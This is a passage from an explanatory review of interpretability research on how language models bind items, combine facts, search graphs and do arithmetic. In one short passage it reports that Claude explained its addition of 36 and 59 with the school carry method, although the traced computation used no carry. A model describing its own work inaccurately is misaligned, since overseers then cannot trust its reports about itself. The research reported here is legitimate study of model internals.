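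*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used longer lists to study how language models do this. It examined nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The usual explanation had been that a model finds the position of the right pair, such as "second", and retrieves the answer from there. The paper tested this explanation against two alternatives by patching the last token's residual stream from one prompt into another.

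In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. Each mechanism predicts a different answer when the stream from the second prompt replaces the stream from the original prompt.

| Mechanism | Information carried over | Answer after patching |
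|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" itself | pie |

The reflexive mechanism solves a problem that arises because attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" cannot receive information about "tea", so the model cannot answer who loves tea by searching for a name marked with "tea". An earlier step has to retrieve a pointer to Tim for a later head to follow. A pointer to "pie" could be mistaken for an answer the model has already chosen, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate test to rule this out.

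With 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from nearby positions, as if the model had stored "around the ninth" instead of "ninth". In the middle, the models relied more on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, whose signals pointed to a single item.

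These mechanisms generalize across content because they work with arbitrary names and objects. The positional mechanism generalizes much less well to longer lists, since a pointer precise enough for two or three pairs becomes unreliable with 20. Earlier studies had mostly found clear positional retrieval in short lists, where this weakness does not appear. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three mechanisms into a causal model whose predictions reached 95% agreement with the language models' next-token probabilities. The combined model also worked on much longer inputs in which ordinary text separated the groups.

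## Combining two facts in one pass

The prompt supplied every fact in the lists of names and drinks, but to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to draw two facts from its weights: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. The second lookup depends on the result of the first. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Texas the bridge entity. If the model answers immediately, without first writing "Texas", it has to complete both lookups in one pass through its layers.

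If a model correctly names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, that doesn't show that it combined the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Dallas and Austin often appear in the same texts, so the model could have memorized that questions about Dallas and a capital usually lead to "Austin".

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph. In simplified form, the graph has three stages:

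1. Features for Dallas, with some help from features for "state", activate features for Texas.
2. In parallel, features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general.
3. Both groups raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through features that promote "Austin" in particular.

Another edge runs directly from the Dallas features to the features that promote "Austin", bypassing the Texas features. The model therefore seems to use a two-step route and a memorized association at the same time.

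Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model no longer answered with a capital.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also describes an experiment that replaced the bridge entity, Texas. The researchers took the California features from the prompt "the capital of the state containing Oakland is" and activated them in the Dallas prompt, while pushing the Texas features below zero. The model answered "Sacramento". The paper gives the results of five such swaps and reports the strength of the inserted features as a multiple of their original activity.

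| Inserted in place of Texas | Strength | Answer | Probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These swaps are good evidence that the answer depends on an intermediate step, because Dallas was still in the prompt, yet its direct link to "Austin" did not decide the answer. The test is slightly biased against that direct link, since pushing the Texas features below zero probably also worked against "Austin". The second lookup also worked for places unrelated to Dallas, but places other than US states needed a much stronger push, which suggests the lookup is not fully general.

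But the swaps don't show that the pathway goes beyond pattern matching. Suppose a model has learned by substitution that "the state containing Dallas" and "the state containing Houston" are interchangeable. It could represent both phrases with the same internal vector, and swapping that vector would change the answer in the same way. Some of the small models described below work like this.

It is also unclear how typical the example is. Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from the successes.

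### When the first lookup finishes too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied two-hop questions on a larger scale. They generated 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped questions that a model could answer with part of the first hop missing, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". They analysed samples of the remaining questions in six Llama and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters.

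To find out what a vector encodes, the researchers inserted it into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe it. When a model had answered correctly, the vector at "Imagine" yielded the bridge entity in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. The vector at the last position yielded the final answer in 71% to 86% of cases. In the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the answer around layer 17.

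Attention has to carry the result from one position to the other. Biran and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to "Imagine" in seven layers at a time, and looked for the bridge entity in the vectors at the last position. They detected the transfer with at least one test in 78% to 97% of the correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers.

This order could explain why models sometimes fail a two-hop question even though they can answer each half separately. By the time the bridge entity arrives, only the later layers remain, and they may not store the second fact. Biran and colleagues tested this idea by taking a vector from a later layer and inserting it at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the model could process it with its early layers. This could correct 32% to 66% of the failures.

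Those figures are best cases, because a question counted as corrected if any combination of source and target layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations, so some corrections may be luck. But at the last position of Llama 2 13B, the corrections mostly came from moving late vectors into early layers, as expected if the explanation is right. The evidence that the first lookup happens late in failed questions is weaker, since the bridge entity appeared later in failures than in successes in only four of the six models.

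All six models date from 2023 and 2024, so these failure rates may not apply to current models. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no exceptions to the expected order in two-hop questions, but in longer chains the final answer could become readable before the first bridge entity. They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once and later attention layers select among them. The direct edge from Dallas to "Austin" would fit this account.

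*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) examined two-hop questions in several languages. It used activation patching to trace the reasoning signal shared between languages to attention rather than MLPs. A model's success depended on how strongly certain attention heads contributed at the answer position. A model may therefore fail because too little of the intermediate result arrives, as well as because it arrives too late.

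### A circuit that forms after memorization

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on invented facts so they could control exactly which combinations of facts a model saw. They created 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts, 40,000 in total. A fact has the form "Dallas, state → Texas", and a combined fact has the form "Dallas, state, capital → Austin".

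Wang and colleagues included all 40,000 single facts in the training data and divided them into two groups, here called ordinary and isolated. The 38,000 ordinary facts also appeared in combinations, and the training data included about 274,000 of these combinations. The 2,000 isolated facts never appeared in a combination. The model had eight layers and read each entity or relation as one token.

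The model learned the training data to over 99% accuracy in about 14,000 steps, but by then it had answered at most 9.2% of new combinations of ordinary facts correctly. With further training, this figure rose to nearly 100%, which took about 50 times as many steps as learning the training data. Researchers call such delayed generalization grokking.

Wang and colleagues located the circuit by activation patching, counting how often each replacement changed the prediction. After removing weak connections, they were left with a small graph. For the input "Dallas, state, capital", it works as follows:

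1. By layer 5, the lower layers have looked up the first fact and written "Texas" into the residual stream at "state".
2. Meanwhile, the stream at "capital" keeps the second relation available.
3. Between layers 5 and 8, the model brings the two together at "capital" and looks up "Austin".

The model already represented "Texas" at layer 5 when the delayed improvement began, but that representation had very little effect on the answer. Its effect grew as accuracy on new combinations rose. The model had probably memorized the answer to each whole combination at first and only later learned to do the second lookup. Finding a bridge entity inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it.

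The change makes sense if training gradually favours solutions that need less storage. Memorizing all the single and combined facts requires about 314,000 entries. The two-step circuit requires at most two copies of the 40,000 single facts, or 80,000 entries. Wang and colleagues found that more combinations per fact made generalization faster, while a larger dataset with the same ratio did not. With 18 combinations per fact, accuracy on new combinations reached 96.7% before the model had finished learning the training data. A stronger penalty on large weights also sped up the change.

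Some of Gibson and colleagues' models went the other way, but they had few enough Markov chains to store them all.

### Known facts that the circuit can't combine

When both facts were isolated ones, the same circuit's accuracy was still zero after 2 million training steps, although the model could recall each fact on its own. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because the second lookup takes place in the upper layers, and training favored storing a fact there only if it appeared as the second step of a combination.

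The researchers then trained the same kind of model to compare two entities. For example, it learned the ages of 1,000 entities and had to report whether one was younger than, older than or the same age as another. This time the model also succeeded on isolated facts. It looked up both ages in parallel, at two positions in the lower layers, and compared them in the upper layers. One store of facts was enough because neither lookup depended on the other's result.

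Both circuits are small and causally important, but only one extends to isolated facts. They differ in whether the lookups happen in parallel or in sequence.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the composition experiment and tested the two steps separately. They also trained looped models, which run the same layers twice and feed the output of the first run into the second. In the main experiment, the looped model ran four layers twice instead of using eight different layers.

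| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Isolated | Ordinary | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Ordinary | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

An isolated fact is therefore a problem only as the second step. When it is the first step, the model just needs to get the right bridge entity from it. Zhang and colleagues replaced the layer-5 vector for a bridge entity with the vector for the same entity from a different fact. The replacement worked increasingly often as training continued, in step with the improvement in the first two rows of the table.

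For the second step, they trace the problem to what the upper layers learn from single facts. When the input is "Texas, capital", the lower layers find "Austin", so the upper layers only pass it on and are never trained to look up the capital from an internal representation of Texas. Consistent with this, a linear formula could predict the final vector from the layer-5 vector almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions.

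Looping removes this division of labour because the layers that read the word "Texas" also have to process the "Texas" that the first run worked out. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the two representations matched. Their cosine similarity was about 0 in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped one. On sentences based on Wikidata, a looped Llama-style model answered 74% of the questions correctly when only the second fact was isolated and 62% when both were. (A chain of thought could help in a similar way, by turning the bridge entity back into a token.)

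The limits of pattern matching don't fully explain the standard transformer's failure. Chang and colleagues define coverage for inputs of the same length. If substitutions could also change the length, training would offer plenty of evidence that "Dallas, state" can replace "Texas" at the start of an input. For example, "Dallas, state, governor" and "Texas, governor" lead to the same person. A learner that used this swap could turn "Dallas, state, capital" into the familiar "Texas, capital" and answer correctly. The standard transformer can't use the swap because it represents Texas one way when it has inferred it and another way when it has read it in the input.

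### How much evidence substitution needs

Wang's models could learn each fact on its own. Chang and colleagues studied a harder situation, in which a model is trained only on the final answers and has to learn that there is an intermediate step. Their main task is the function f2(f1(x1, x2), x3) introduced earlier, with 50 possible tokens and two tables of 2,500 random entries each. The training data used only a random 70% of the entries in each table.

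They trained GPT-2-style models with eight layers and 12 attention heads per layer. One test used new combinations of table entries, each of which had appeared in training. Those entries allowed about 61,000 combinations, including the ones used for training. In the other test, every combination included at least one entry that had never appeared in training.

If a learner accepts two pairs as interchangeable after seeing them give the same answer once, 5,000 training examples were enough to put the whole first test inside coverage. The models needed more evidence than that. Chang and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 examples and sorted the test inputs by how many supporting contexts they had. In the earlier arithmetic example, the 3 is one supporting context, because (2, 5) and (1, 6) both gave 21 when followed by 3.

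Accuracy rose with the number of supporting contexts. The models learned inputs with many contexts quickly, but accuracy on those with few still lagged after tens of thousands of passes through the data. On inputs outside coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2% regardless of training time. With about 20,000 examples, a third of possible combinations, the models abruptly began to answer everything on the first test correctly.

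In the successful models, pairs with the same intermediate value had similar vectors, which formed clusters. The clusters were tighter for pairs with more supporting contexts and did not form for pairs outside coverage. Causal tests confirmed that the models used these clusters to produce their answers. A model that relies on substitution can therefore have a clear, causally important intermediate state, like the Texas features in Claude.

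Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a learner needs if it generalizes only within coverage. For a set of n tokens and a requirement of k supporting contexts, the number of training examples must grow roughly as

N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

ignoring logarithmic factors. A rough count leads to the same exponent. Suppose the training data include a share p of all n³ inputs. Two pairs with the same intermediate value both appear with a given third token with probability p², so they have about np² supporting contexts. If that number is small, the probability of having at least k is about (np²)^k. Each pair has about n possible partners and needs to be linked to at least one, so n(np²)^k must be about 1. Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives the formula.

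The data required grows as a power of the number of tokens. The exponent is 2 if one supporting context is enough, 2.25 if the learner needs two, and close to 2.5 if it needs many. Chang and colleagues measured 2.26 in their models. With that exponent, ten times as many tokens require about 180 times as much data, although each table has only 100 times as many entries. For a task with three steps, the measured exponent was 2.58.

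Larger models did not need noticeably less data. The exponents stayed about the same in GPT-2 models from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The two-hop exponent was also within the predicted range for Mamba, an architecture without attention, so the requirement seems to come from the data rather than from how attention selects positions.

With random tables, models can generalize only by substitution, so the experiments measure how transformers use the evidence for substitution and where substitution stops working. They don't show that transformers are limited to it. Li and Webb's models generalized beyond coverage on a task with a rule to discover, and Zhang's looped models used the same lookup procedure for both steps.

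Wang's result is stronger evidence of a weakness in standard transformers because the model could already answer questions about each of the two facts it failed to combine.

### When one input takes two routes

Substitution becomes much harder when the same input affects the answer in two ways. In another of Chang and colleagues' tasks, x2 enters both the first step and the second. Suppose, for example, that the function is (x1 + x2) × x3 + x2. The pairs (2, 5) and (1, 6) have the same sum, but when followed by 3 they give 26 and 27. A learner that sees only the answers therefore gets no evidence that the pairs are interchangeable in the first step.

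Two pairs can now be interchangeable only if they share both their intermediate value and their second token, x2. In a random table with 50 tokens, a pair shares its intermediate value with about 49 others on average, but only about one of those has the same second token. The learner therefore loses nearly all the substitutions that made the first task possible.

The models failed to generalize fully even with 50,000 training examples, which included most of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did not do significantly better, and Mamba failed too. A GPT-2 model reached 96% accuracy, but only after 36,000 passes through the data. Its internal vectors were grouped by the intermediate value and x2 together, with almost no sign of grouping by the intermediate value alone.

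The model nearly always gave the right answer, but it had in effect learned a separate version of the first step for each value of x2 instead of finding the two-step structure. Researchers looking for a single representation of the intermediate value would have found none. Having the model write out that value reduced the data it needed but didn't completely solve the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that planning problems may be difficult for similar reasons, since one condition can affect a plan at several points.

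### How training builds a chain of lookups

Two-hop questions can also draw on facts in the prompt. Given "Dallas Texas, Oakland California, Texas Austin, Dallas", a model could match "Dallas" to "Texas", then "Texas" to "Austin", and answer "Austin". *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of how models learn such tasks.

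They describe the weights of an attention head as a sum of elementary actions, such as attending to the previous position or matching the current token with what an earlier head retrieved. They prove that if a model's weights start as a combination of these actions, the average training update keeps them that way. They can then describe training with a handful of numbers instead of millions of weights.

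The proof relies on symmetry in the data. If consistently renaming the tokens produces an equally likely set of examples, the average update must strengthen or weaken a rule for all tokens equally. This gives a mathematical reason for Li and Webb's finding that models learned abstract rules when tokens had no fixed roles.

The theory's main analysis makes strict assumptions: no MLPs, fixed value matrices and token vectors that are all perpendicular to each other. Musat and colleagues prove only that once weights have this form, they keep it during training. In their experiments, ordinary training moved models towards this form, but they have not proved that it must.

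They examined competition between circuits in the simpler case of one lookup. A two-layer model with one head per layer has 28 possible directions of this kind, and learning was concentrated in four. Three make up an induction head, which finds the answer in the prompt, while the fourth stores each token's usual partner in the weights. The memorized association developed first and left the induction head with little to learn from. If r is the share of queries with rare tokens and v is the share of the others whose partner in the prompt differs from the usual one, the association reduces the induction head's average training signal to a fraction

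r + (1 − r)v

of its original size. If both shares are 10%, only 19% of the signal remains. Repeating the relevant pair in the prompt strengthens the signal in proportion to the number of repeats, as long as many more irrelevant pairs are present.

Something similar may happen with facts stored in the weights. If a model can already answer many questions about Dallas from a direct association with Austin, training on those questions would do little to teach it the two-step route through Texas. Musat and colleagues did not test this, but it would help explain why shortcuts persist alongside two-step pathways.

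To study two lookups in one pass, the researchers trained deeper attention-only models and searched the weights for the circuits that had formed. They expressed the weights as elementary actions and removed the actions that didn't affect performance. The method recovered complete two-hop circuits, which included actions that weren't needed to follow the chain. Some of these extra actions slightly improved accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A search that treats each head as a single unit would miss them, because they belong to heads that also carry out the lookups.

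## Search and arithmetic

Path-finding and arithmetic have known algorithms that work on inputs of any size, so researchers can compare a model's pathway with a correct procedure and choose test cases that a shortcut would get wrong. In path-finding, attention heads carry out most of the search, whereas in arithmetic they mainly bring the numbers to one position, where MLPs combine them.

### How depth limits a search

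A graph is a set of nodes joined by links. For example, a model might have to find a path from 3 to 7 in a prompt that lists the links "5→2, 3→8, 2→7, 8→5". An attention head can follow a link much as an induction head continues a sequence. An early head copies the start of each link to the position of its end, so one position records both 2 and 7. A later head that searches for 7 finds this position and retrieves 2. The next layer can then search for 2 and retrieve 5. Each layer follows only one link, because a head cannot search for 2 until an earlier layer has retrieved it.

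The search goes faster if each node's position stores a set of all the nodes found so far. Suppose every set covers the nodes within r links. Copying the set of another node r links away extends a node's own set to 2r links. A head can extend it to 3r links by matching any two nodes whose sets overlap, because such nodes can be 2r links apart and the copied set reaches another r links.

| What each layer does | Greatest distance after L layers | With 2 layers | With 6 layers |
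|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one link | L − 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Joins two sets end to end | 2^(L − 1) | 2 | 32 |
| Joins sets that overlap | 3^L | 9 | 729 |

The first two rows assume that the first layer only connects the two ends of each link. The last row assumes that the input already lists each node's neighbours. Under all three methods, a fixed number of layers sets a maximum distance, but the limit matters much less when the distance doubles or triples with each layer.

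### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found the complete one-link-per-layer method and part of a faster one in a single model. They trained the model, which had six layers with one head each, on 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes. Given a tree's links, a goal and the root, the model had to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

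The model searches upward from the goal. Each node has only one parent, so it avoids the choice of branch that a search from the root would face at every fork. Its first layer copies the goal to the last position, and the heads in the next five layers each climb one level. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on another tree with the same node at that height above the goal. If the head supplies only the identity of that node, the replacement should change nothing. For paths of up to five links, the model kept nearly all of its performance.

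When a path has more than five links, five heads can't climb all of it from the goal. The model partly gets around this by also climbing from several other nodes at the same time. It stores these stretches of path at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as those of commas, and the last layers join them to the stretch that leads up from the goal. When the researchers replaced the stored stretches with ones from other trees, predictions hardly changed for paths of up to five links but changed considerably for longer ones.

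The model also has a shortcut for long paths. Its last two layers raise the score of any child of the current node that has children of its own. In a tree of only 16 nodes, a long path leaves few nodes for side branches, so the child that isn't a dead end is often the right choice. The rule would work poorly in a large tree with long side branches. The 99.7% score therefore depends on both a real search procedure, limited by depth, and a guess that works because the trees are small.

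### Searching from every node at once

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used graphs that had one-way links and could have several routes between nodes. The model had to name the next node on a path from a start node to a goal node. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of links a model must search before it can tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

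In one experiment, six-layer models were trained on 883 million graph-search examples with up to 41 nodes. Simple random graphs rarely require much lookahead, and a model trained on them scored 93% at a lookahead of 4 but only 26% at 5. A model of the same depth and size was almost perfect at every lookahead up to 20 when its training graphs covered all of these lookaheads equally and offered no useful shortcuts. The first model's failure therefore came from its training data.

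Saparov and colleagues then worked out which attention connections mattered for individual inputs. In the successful model, each node's position stored a set of reachable nodes, and successive layers joined these sets. For 92% to 99% of test examples, depending on the lookahead, an unbroken series of joins connected every node on the path to the answer. In an untrained model, this was true of almost no examples.

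In the model trained on simple random graphs, the same analysis found such a series in at least 88% of examples at a lookahead of 5, even though the model got most of those examples wrong. A pathway that looks like the right algorithm can therefore be present without determining the answer.

The successful procedure also had a limited range. A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 scored 99% at 13 and 96% at 14, but 84% at 15 and 53% at 17. Six layers could in principle reach 32 links by doubling, but training did not require the model to use that full range, and it often joined smaller sets than the largest available.

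Larger graphs were harder to learn even with suitable data. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starting points for each graph size. As the maximum size increased towards 50 nodes, the share of models that learned the task fell to almost zero. Eight layers are deep enough for such graphs, and the training program generated new examples continuously, so neither depth nor a shortage of data explains this well. The most likely cause is optimization, meaning training doesn't find a solution the network could represent.

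Increasing the model from 0.9 million to 60 million parameters did not reliably reduce the training it needed on graphs of 31 nodes. Saparov and colleagues take this as a sign that scale alone won't produce robust search. But 60 million parameters is very small for a language model, and they acknowledge that much larger models might behave differently. When they had models write out their search one step at a time, the models needed only a few layers, but larger graphs were still harder to learn. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) is a theoretical study of the same trade-off between text length and number of layers, for path-finding in trees.

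### A perfect score from counting neighbours

A model can be almost perfect on new graphs like those it was trained on without having learned to search. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?*, trained two-layer transformers to identify which pairs of nodes in a graph are connected by a path. The graphs had 20 nodes, and each pair had an 8% chance of a direct link. In almost every new graph of this kind, the models classified every pair correctly.

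The models' scores fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate cliques (groups in which every node links directly to all the others). More layers and different training settings did not help.

To explain the failure, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer that keeps each layer's output separate and doesn't force attention weights to sum to one. If the model treats all nodes alike, the score between nodes u and v in the first layer has two parts, which in simplified form are

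score(u, v) = a × (neighbours shared by u and v) + b × (neighbours of u) × (neighbours of v)

where each node counts as its own neighbour, and training sets a and b. The first part is above zero only if the nodes are at most two links apart. Repeated over several layers, it traces actual paths. The second part ignores paths and gives a high score to any two nodes with many neighbours.

Counting neighbours works fairly well on random graphs, because well-connected nodes usually belong to the same large group. It fails on two cliques, where every node has many neighbours but cannot reach half of the other nodes. It also fails on two chains, because nearly all nodes in both chains have the same number of neighbours.

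Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified model with L layers can be right about every graph in which connected nodes are at most 3^L links apart. They also proved that no such model without negative weights can do this for all graphs with longer distances. In experiments that allowed negative weights, two-layer models were reliable up to exactly 9 links and three-layer models up to exactly 27. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 links.

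The nodes at the two ends of a ten-node chain are nine links apart, so the two-layer models were deep enough for the test. They failed because their training data included graphs with longer distances. When two connected nodes are too far apart for the model to trace the path, increasing b can correct its answer but increasing a can't. Pairs in separate groups push b down, because a large b makes the model classify them as connected. Training therefore favours neighbour-counting if there are enough connected pairs beyond the model's range.

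This analysis suggests removing training graphs that are too hard for the model. Standard two-layer transformers trained only on graphs with distances of up to nine links succeeded on the two-chain test. One-layer models, which can reach three links, did best with a limit of three. With a limit of two, they learned a procedure that worked for short chains but not for slightly longer ones, so removing too many graphs also does harm. A limit of four encouraged the shortcut, although a small share of graphs beyond the three-link limit did no damage.

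Depth and training data both contributed to this failure. The model's depth limited which examples it could solve by tracing paths, and training on examples beyond that limit taught it a shortcut that it also used on graphs well within the limit.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models that learn arithmetic from ordinary text may never learn the method taught in school. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 8B represents each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it reads this problem as four tokens and answers with one.

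In activation patching experiments, only a few attention heads had a large effect, and each copied a number or the operation sign to the last position. From layer 16 onwards, a simple classifier could extract the answer from that position. The only important components in those layers were MLPs, so attention delivers the inputs and the later MLPs produce the answer. This circuit's faithfulness was 96% when everything outside it was replaced by average values, measured on problems that the full model solves.

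The researchers then patched individual neurons. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLPs were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. Many followed simple rules. One, for example, was active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to the range or the last digit of one input. For 226 − 68, many such rules each slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

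To classify the neurons, the researchers compared the problems that activated each one most strongly with the problems that fit each candidate rule. They assigned a neuron to a rule if the two lists overlapped by more than 60%. This classified 91% of the important neurons. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, and the 60% threshold allows for rules that fit only loosely.

Removing neurons gave better evidence that the rules matter. Before any were removed, the model answered about 95% of the selected problems correctly. Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that type applied, and by less on others. One type of rule rarely determines the answer alone, because several others support the same answer. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 25 most relevant neurons per layer for each problem reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

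The model's errors do not seem to come from missing rules. Problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons than problems it got right, but those neurons added less total support for the right answer. Such errors would be expected if the model reaches its answers by adding up the effects of imprecise rules.

### How separate rules can form a procedure

The study that traced the Dallas question, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the size of the answer by combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". A parallel route gets the last digit from a memorized rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together, the two routes give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

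Neither route gives the answer alone, but together they work for any two-digit sum if the estimate is within five of the right answer. They don't carry a 1 from the last digits to the tens, but when asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in school, including the carry.

The rule for adding 6 and 9 is a memorized table entry, but the model also uses it outside arithmetic problems. For example, the rule helps it predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, because the model adds the volume number to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

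In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a more unified procedure. They found that three language models represent numbers on a helix, and suggest that the models add by rotating it, much as one adds hours on a clock. On a circle with period T, a number n is at 360n/T degrees. With a period of 10, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. Their sum is 504 degrees, the same position as 144 degrees, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14.

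In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that carry out this kind of addition. Twenty-eight neurons in the layer-18 MLP form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group calculates the sum on its own circle. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* illustrates this with 6 + 8, where the results include remainders of 0 for period 2 and 4 for periods 5 and 10. The shorter periods seem to make the answer more precise, since removing the two period-2 neurons raised the probability of the numbers next to the correct answer.

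Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%, although both tests left the rest of the model intact.

Each of these neurons looks like a heuristic because it responds to a property such as whether the sum is even, but together they calculate a consistent set of remainders. The same neurons can therefore be described as both a bag of heuristics and an algorithm, at least for part of the computation.

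The model uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 and converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues tested this by inserting the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, which made the model answer "February". Inserting the result of the month question into an addition problem made the model answer 14 or, in some cases, 114. The inserted values also differed for 3 and 15, although both correspond to March, so the model had calculated an ordinary sum before it chose a month.

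The confusion between 14 and 114 shows a limit of this method. Every period in the list divides evenly into 100, so the two numbers have the same position on every circle. The model needs another signal to distinguish the hundreds. Feucht and colleagues suggest that questions about dates and times never required such a signal.

Converting the sum back into a month is less reliable. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 36.3% of all questions when sums went up to 96. In Feucht and colleagues' experiments, many wrong answers followed a correct addition. For example, the model gave the wrong answer for the month twenty months after October, although it had correctly computed the sum as 30. The addition works in a new context, but the full procedure does not extend to large sums.

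*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that Llama-3 models also share arithmetic neurons between plain sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved an addition or subtraction problem in one form but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures. This shows that later layers use these neurons' activity in the same way in all three forms. But some of the copied neurons directly promote the right answer, so the result doesn't show that the failed run had nearly solved the problem.

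### Why multiplication is hard to learn

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, compared training methods for multiplying two four-digit numbers. If a(i) and b(j) are the digits, counted from the right and starting at zero, the steps for digit k of the answer are

t(k) = Σ a(i) b(j) + carry(k − 1), over all pairs with i + j = k

digit(k) = remainder of t(k) after division by 10

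carry(k) = whole part of t(k) / 10

For 12 × 34, t(0) is 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8. t(1) is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. t(2) is 1 × 3 plus the carry, which is 4, so the answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, the middle digits depend on many more products of digits. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten.

A two-layer transformer trained on problems and answers got under 1% of whole answers right, although it predicted about 81% of individual digits correctly. A 12-layer model did no better. Both quickly learned the digits at the ends of the answer but never learned the four middle ones.

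The same two-layer model reached 100% with implicit chain of thought. The training examples for this method at first include worked steps, which the researchers gradually remove until only the problem and answer remain. The trained model then calculates the answer without writing any steps. Standard training failed because the model settled into a solution that small adjustments to its weights could not improve, even though a much better one existed. Depth was not the cause, since two layers are enough.

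The successful model has a sparse attention pattern shaped like a tree. Heads in the first layer attend to one digit from each number and store information about the pair. When the model predicts a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the few positions that hold the relevant pairs. The first layer can store pairs at the positions of later digits and symbols before the model uses them.

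Bai and colleagues then trained the model without worked steps but gave it the extra task of predicting t(k) from the output of two attention heads. The model reached 99% accuracy. Attention trees formed again, but one head also attended to all the digits it needed at once, so multiplication does not depend on every head being highly selective. The extra task fixed the optimization problem by specifying which intermediate value to calculate. Designing such a task requires knowing the procedure in advance, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their fix is specific to multiplication.

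The model trained on about 80,000 of the roughly 80 million possible problems, so it could not have memorized the answers. But it was tested only on four-digit numbers, which leaves open whether it would work on longer ones.

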